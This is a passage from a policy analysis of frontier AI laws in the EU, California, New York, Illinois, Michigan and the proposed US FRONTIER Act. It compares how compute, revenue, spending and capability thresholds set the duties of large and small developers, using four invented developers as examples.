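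No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories. DeepSeek and others may have found the Code too burdensome, but they may also have had no model above the threshold or not wanted to share confidential reports with a foreign regulator. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so at least one company accepted the chapter with the most demanding duties while rejecting the others.

Delayed releases would be better evidence of a heavy burden. The law firm Slaughter and May predicts that some developers will hold features or products back from Europe because they may have to build compliance into the model itself, and running a separate version for each region often takes too much computing power. But this is a forecast, and the best-known delays so far involved large companies and other laws. In 2024, Apple postponed some AI features in the EU because of the bloc's competition rules for digital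 platforms, and Meta withheld a model there amid a dispute about privacy law.

California's experience will not settle the question soon either. SB 53 does not require the state to separate small developers from large ones in its yearly incident summaries, and smaller frontier developers file so few documents that officials will have little information about the law's burden on them. A short, confidential survey of legal fees, staff time and postponed releases would provide better evidence than either side has now.

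### Pressure below the threshold

These laws can affect companies they don't cover. Suppose a bank wants to buy access to a start-up's model, which was trained with 10^24 FLOP. The bank's lawyers have read the safety frameworks that large labs publish, so they ask the start-up for one too. No law requires the start-up to write it, but the start-up could lose the contract if it refuses.

A rule for one company can become a contract term for its supplier. Slaughter and May describe an example from another part of the AI Act, which is unrelated to compute thresholds. Companies that offer AI systems must mark AI-generated content so that software can recognize it. The rule does not directly bind the companies that supply the underlying models, but their customers are asking them for marking tools.

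The same firm sees developers under pressure to sign the EU's codes of practice, both from the AI Office and because their competitors have signed. Some of these developers don't know how much protection signing would give them. Small developers may find the pressure harder to resist if large customers start to treat a signature as a mark of quality.

SB 53 encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold. A company might reasonably hesitate to report such incidents when its competitors can keep theirs private.

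The indirect burdens that customers impose are probably lighter than legal duties because a company can negotiate them. Some are also useful. A bank, for example, should ask how a model behaves before relying on it. But nobody has measured how often customers make such demands, and the law firm that describes them also sells advice on meeting them.

### The complaint that small developers get off too lightly

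Other critics worry instead that relief exempts developers whose models are just as dangerous. Suppose a start-up with $3 billion in funding and no revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Nobody could then recall the model, even if it could help a novice make a pathogen. Yet SB 53 would not have required the start-up to test for that ability or protect the weights before publishing them.

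The gap is wider for a small developer that does not release its model, because it does not have to produce a transparency report or send the state the summaries of internal risks that large developers must send. It can even lend the model to another company without producing the report, if the main purpose is development or evaluation. This matters most for companies such as Safe Superintelligence, which has said it plans to build a superintelligent system before selling ordinary products.

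The EU largely avoids this problem among models above its threshold, because its relief does not remove the duties to test a model, reduce its risks and secure it. But it has a similar gap below the threshold. Slaughter and May point out that a specialized model for biological research or for finding software flaws could be very risky but not general enough, or not trained with enough compute, to count as a systemic-risk model. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as systemic-risk, but not a model that does only one thing.

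California's Department of Technology could address the gap for rich start-ups in its yearly review. SB 53 requires the department to recommend how to define a large frontier developer so that the term covers "well-resourced" companies. A company with billions of dollars in cash is well resourced in the ordinary sense, but the current definition is based only on revenue.

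## Do tiered rules fit the burden to the developer better?

Legislators have used revenue, training cost and spending on AI development to decide which developers should have the heaviest duties, and some scholars would rather regulate companies than models. The same developer can owe a full set of duties under one of these designs and almost none under another.

### Compute, cost and spending

The EU first sorts models by training compute alone, with thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, but lets the Commission add or exempt individual models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models rather than by a fixed figure. A provider whose model has passed 10^25 FLOP but is far behind the leading models therefore has a reasonable case for leaving the upper tier, and that case should get stronger as the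 leading models improve.

The three US states combine a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. They have no higher tier, so a company with $600 million in revenue has the same list of duties as one with twenty times as much.

California's vetoed SB 1047 combined a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a training-cost threshold of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that legislators added the cost test because critics expected falling prices to bring many non-frontier models above the compute threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $80 million, for example, $100 million would buy 1.25 × 10^26, and the bill would apply only from that point. If prices then halved, the effective threshold would double to 2.5 × 10^26 without new legislation.

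The first version of New York's RAISE Act used similar tests. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), it covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in aggregate on computing for such models. A cumulative total never falls, so a developer that stopped training models would have stayed covered. FPF describes the $100 million as annual spending, in which case such a developer could have stopped being covered.

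Michigan's pending *House Bill No. 4668* (Michigan Legislature, 2025) would measure computing in dollars rather than operations. It would cover a developer that has made one model with at least $5 million of computing and, in the past 12 months, one or more models with at least $100 million in total. The bill values computing at US cloud prices, so a company that owns its chips can't report a lower figure. Four models at $30 million each would be enough. But a company that finished a dangerous model 13 months ago and has only sold access to it since might no longer be covered. CSIS found in mid-2026 that the bill was not close to final approval.

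The federal FRONTIER Act would add another tier at the top. A June 2026 draft used a single revenue line of $500 million, according to ArcaMax. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, sets tiers by what a frontier developer and its affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending, would need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. Every six months, a licensed outside organization would assess whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank.

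### Four developers under the current laws

The table applies the laws to four invented developers. Each trained its own model, offers it in the EU and all three states, and has no controlling owner.

| Developer | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** $12 billion revenue, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Full systemic-risk duties | Full duties | Full duties, including registration and fees | Registration, fees and reports from 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
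| **B:** $40 million revenue, $2 billion raised, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Full systemic-risk duties; simpler paperwork under the Code if it has few enough staff | Basic facts about each model, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Basic facts and incident reports | Same as California, with a shorter reporting deadline |
| **C:** €300 million revenue, 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Full systemic-risk duties | None | None | None |
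| **D:** $100 billion conglomerate, 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates the model | None | None | None |

A has the heaviest duties everywhere, which fits both its model and its means.

B is the clearest mismatch. Its model took two-thirds as much compute as A's, and its investors have given it $2 billion, yet no state requires it to write a framework, assess catastrophic risks or protect its weights. The states put B in the lower tier because it has sold little so far, which is weak evidence about its model's danger or its ability to pay. Its few duties are also hard to enforce, because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, limits its main civil penalties to large developers, as do the laws in California and Illinois. In the EU, B could be fined up to €15 million, which is more than a third of its annual revenue but less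 than 1% of the money it has raised.

Rules based on cost would treat B differently. At $80 million per 10^26 operations, its model cost about $160 million to train. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have covered B at that cost, and Michigan's bill would cover it if B finished the model within the past year. B might also count as large under the FRONTIER Act, but only if it had spent half of the money it raised on AI development and earned just over $50 million in three years. A lab with no sales would not count as large under that act, however much it spent.

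C has the opposite problem. It trained its model with a fifth as much compute as B used, but in the EU it has the same systemic-risk duties as A. Its turnover is twice the limit for a small mid-cap, so it probably gets no concessions unless its balance sheet is unusually small. C can be fined up to €15 million, which is 5% of its turnover, while A can be fined up to 3% of its turnover.

Whether C's burden is disproportionate depends partly on which harms the law is meant to prevent. The EU also wants to prevent large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, and a lower threshold is consistent with those aims because weaker models could contribute to such harms. If the main worry is mass death from a pathogen, the case for giving C the same duties as A depends much more on what C's model can do.

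D is by far the richest of the four and has the fewest duties. This makes sense if its model is only a modest experiment. Bommasani and colleagues warned that size thresholds could cover established firms that are just exploring AI, and the states avoid this by requiring a large training run as well as large revenue. But a model can be harmful even if its training run was small. If D's general-purpose model were unusually good at designing pathogens, the Commission could designate it, whereas the states would have to change their laws to cover it.

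### The jump at $500 million

Suppose a frontier developer's annual revenue grows from $495 million to $505 million. On the following January 1, the full duties begin in California and New York, including fees in New York. Illinois also charges fees from the start and will require a framework and an audit from 2028.

This adds major duties at a relatively small cost. By the earlier estimates, the company would pay about $400,000 for an audit, $667,000 for the two states' fees and up to $283,000 for the first year's paperwork. The total of up to $1.35 million is about 0.27% of its revenue, although testing and security could cost much more if the company had neglected them. Few companies would turn away customers to save that amount. Putting off some invoices would usually delay the duties by only a year, and splitting the company in two wouldn't help, because the laws add affiliates' revenue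 together.

An acquisition is harder to handle. If D bought B in June, B would probably become a large frontier developer that day, because the laws count its affiliates' revenue from the previous year. B would immediately need a published framework in California and New York. It also couldn't lawfully operate its model in New York until it had filed a disclosure statement. Neither state gives newly large developers extra time. Illinois allows 90 days, but only for the audit.

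The simplest remedy is a phase-in period. The FRONTIER Act would allow 90 days for both the framework and the first audit. But a company could release a dangerous model during those 90 days without having written any rules for it. Legislators could reduce this danger by requiring a short risk assessment for any release in the meantime.

Duties could also grow with a company's revenue or spending. The FRONTIER Act does this for outside checks, and its 36-month period reduces the effect of one exceptional year. But it would recalculate each developer's status on the first day of every month, so a company near a cutoff would have to keep checking. It also counts spending on security and evaluation toward the $1 billion cutoff, which gives a company just below it a small reason to spend less on safety.

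Some duties are hard to scale down for smaller developers. A state can easily halve a fee for a company with half the revenue, but half a test for pathogen risk might be worthless. Protecting only some copies of a model's weights would still leave the model open to theft, because a thief needs only one copy.

A third option is to base duties on what a model can do. Every frontier developer could run a short set of tests, and only those whose models showed dangerous abilities would take on the full duties. B would then have to protect its weights if its model could help a novice make a pathogen, whatever its revenue. Michigan's bill would do this in part by letting a covered developer leave low-risk models out of its safety protocol if it explained how it identified them. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to go further and have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation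 develop a definition based on capabilities.

Such a rule would fit the risk better than any financial line, but Ball and Ramakrishnan see serious problems with it. Developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding them would bring more duties. These abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Mandatory tests would largely solve the first problem, but they would not help a developer that needs to know its duties before it starts training, and they would strain the small supply of qualified evaluators.

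### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly stop using the properties of a developer's models to decide whether the law covers it. As an illustration, they describe a law that would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They leave open how strict the duties should be.

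Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drugmaker's conduct rarely makes a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory. US law therefore regulates many financial firms as companies but approves drugs one at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is closer to finance, because its products change quickly and some of the worst failures don't come from any single model. For example, a spy could steal a secret training method, or an employee could sabotage the systems that monitor for dangerous behavior.

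Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. A developer might have one model that works well on its own but knows no dangerous biology, and a much weaker model that knows some. If staff connect them, the combination could pose a risk that testing each model separately would miss.

Company-based rules would also avoid disputes about whether a model is new or "substantially modified", the test for when the state laws require a new transparency report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of their models. Between reports, a company would disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities or risks substantially, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

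A company might try to evade a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that a sham would be obvious in such a small industry. They worry more that companies spending far less than $1 billion may one day build models that can help people make biological weapons. They admit they have no very good answer to this, but think the companies with the most advanced models would still need rules of their own.

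The $1 billion line would cover B only if B spent, or planned to spend, more than half of its $2 billion in a single year. It could also cover D if D spent heavily on research without training anything near the frontier. A company-based rule is therefore good at identifying developers with resources, but it can miss a dangerous model that was built cheaply.

The state laws already mix the two approaches. A developer comes under the law by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, but a large developer's framework must then cover areas such as internal governance and incident response. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step. It would still leave part of the two-model problem unsolved if the weaker model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, because the framework only has to cover frontier models.

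### Who can move the lines?

Fixed thresholds cover more developers over time even if nobody amends them. With inflation of 3% a year, the states' $500 million revenue threshold will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, so it will gradually reach smaller companies. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will also train models using more than 10^26 operations.

| Law | Who can change the thresholds? | Reviews |
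|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by delegated act (a form of secondary legislation) | As technology develops |
| California SB 53 | The Legislature | Department of Technology recommends changes yearly, first by January 1, 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | The legislature | Regulator's yearly report, from January 2028, includes any recommended changes |
| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature | Same, by January 2029 |
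| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The Commerce Department, but only upward | At least every two years |

The Center for Data Innovation points out that the AI Act lists more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons to amend the EU's thresholds. New York's regulator can make rules, but the compute and revenue thresholds are set by statute. Even if California's Legislature acts on the first recommendations in 2027, a new definition would not normally take effect until January 2028.

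The FRONTIER Act would give companies at least 180 days' notice of a change, and its ban on lowering the thresholds would protect small developers from suddenly coming under the law. But if a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations proved able to help a novice make a pathogen, officials could not extend the law to its developer without an act of Congress.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the definitions under review as "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." The department has considerable freedom in what it recommends, and could propose changing the revenue figure or replacing revenue with another test. Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to be ready for both kinds of change. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that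 will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

If California alone adopted a new definition, however, a developer could count as large there but not in New York, and would lose some of the savings from nearly identical laws. SB 53 directs the department to align with any federal definition to the extent consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's tiers, the department would therefore have a strong reason to recommend a test based on AI spending.

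### A better fit or a simpler rule?

SB 53, as archived by AGORA, directs the department to aim for definitions that are simple to apply, that developers can check in advance, and that outsiders can verify. Tests that fit a developer's risk or resources most closely tend to do worse on these criteria.

| Test | Can a developer know before training? | Can outsiders check? | Would it put B in the top tier? |
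|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Roughly, by estimating it | Yes |
| Last year's revenue | Yes | Usually for listed companies, seldom for private ones | No |
| Cost of training | Roughly | Seldom | Yes, at the prices assumed above |
| Yearly AI spending | Yes, from its budget | Seldom | Only if it spends fast enough |
| Tested capabilities | No | Only with access to the model | Only if tests show danger |

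CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* calls training compute relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify, and notes that a high threshold automatically exempts smaller developers because training runs above it are so expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less sure that counting compute will stay simple. They ask, for example, whether a developer must count a failed training run that it restarts from a saved copy, and warn that states with identical thresholds could answer such questions differently.

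Spending can also be hard to define. If D's engineers divide their time between a language model and factory software, its accountants would have to decide how much of their pay to count. Revenue is easier to define, but it gives the wrong answer for B.

California could correct that fairly simply by also treating a frontier developer as large if it has raised more than, say, $1 billion from investors. A start-up knows this figure before it begins training and often announces its funding rounds, so outsiders could check it more easily than AI spending. The test would be crude, since it would cover a company that had already spent most of the money. Legislators would also need to decide how to count loans and free computing from a cloud company. But the test would apply only to developers that had trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For them, even a few million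 dollars of compliance work would be small compared with the cost of the training run.
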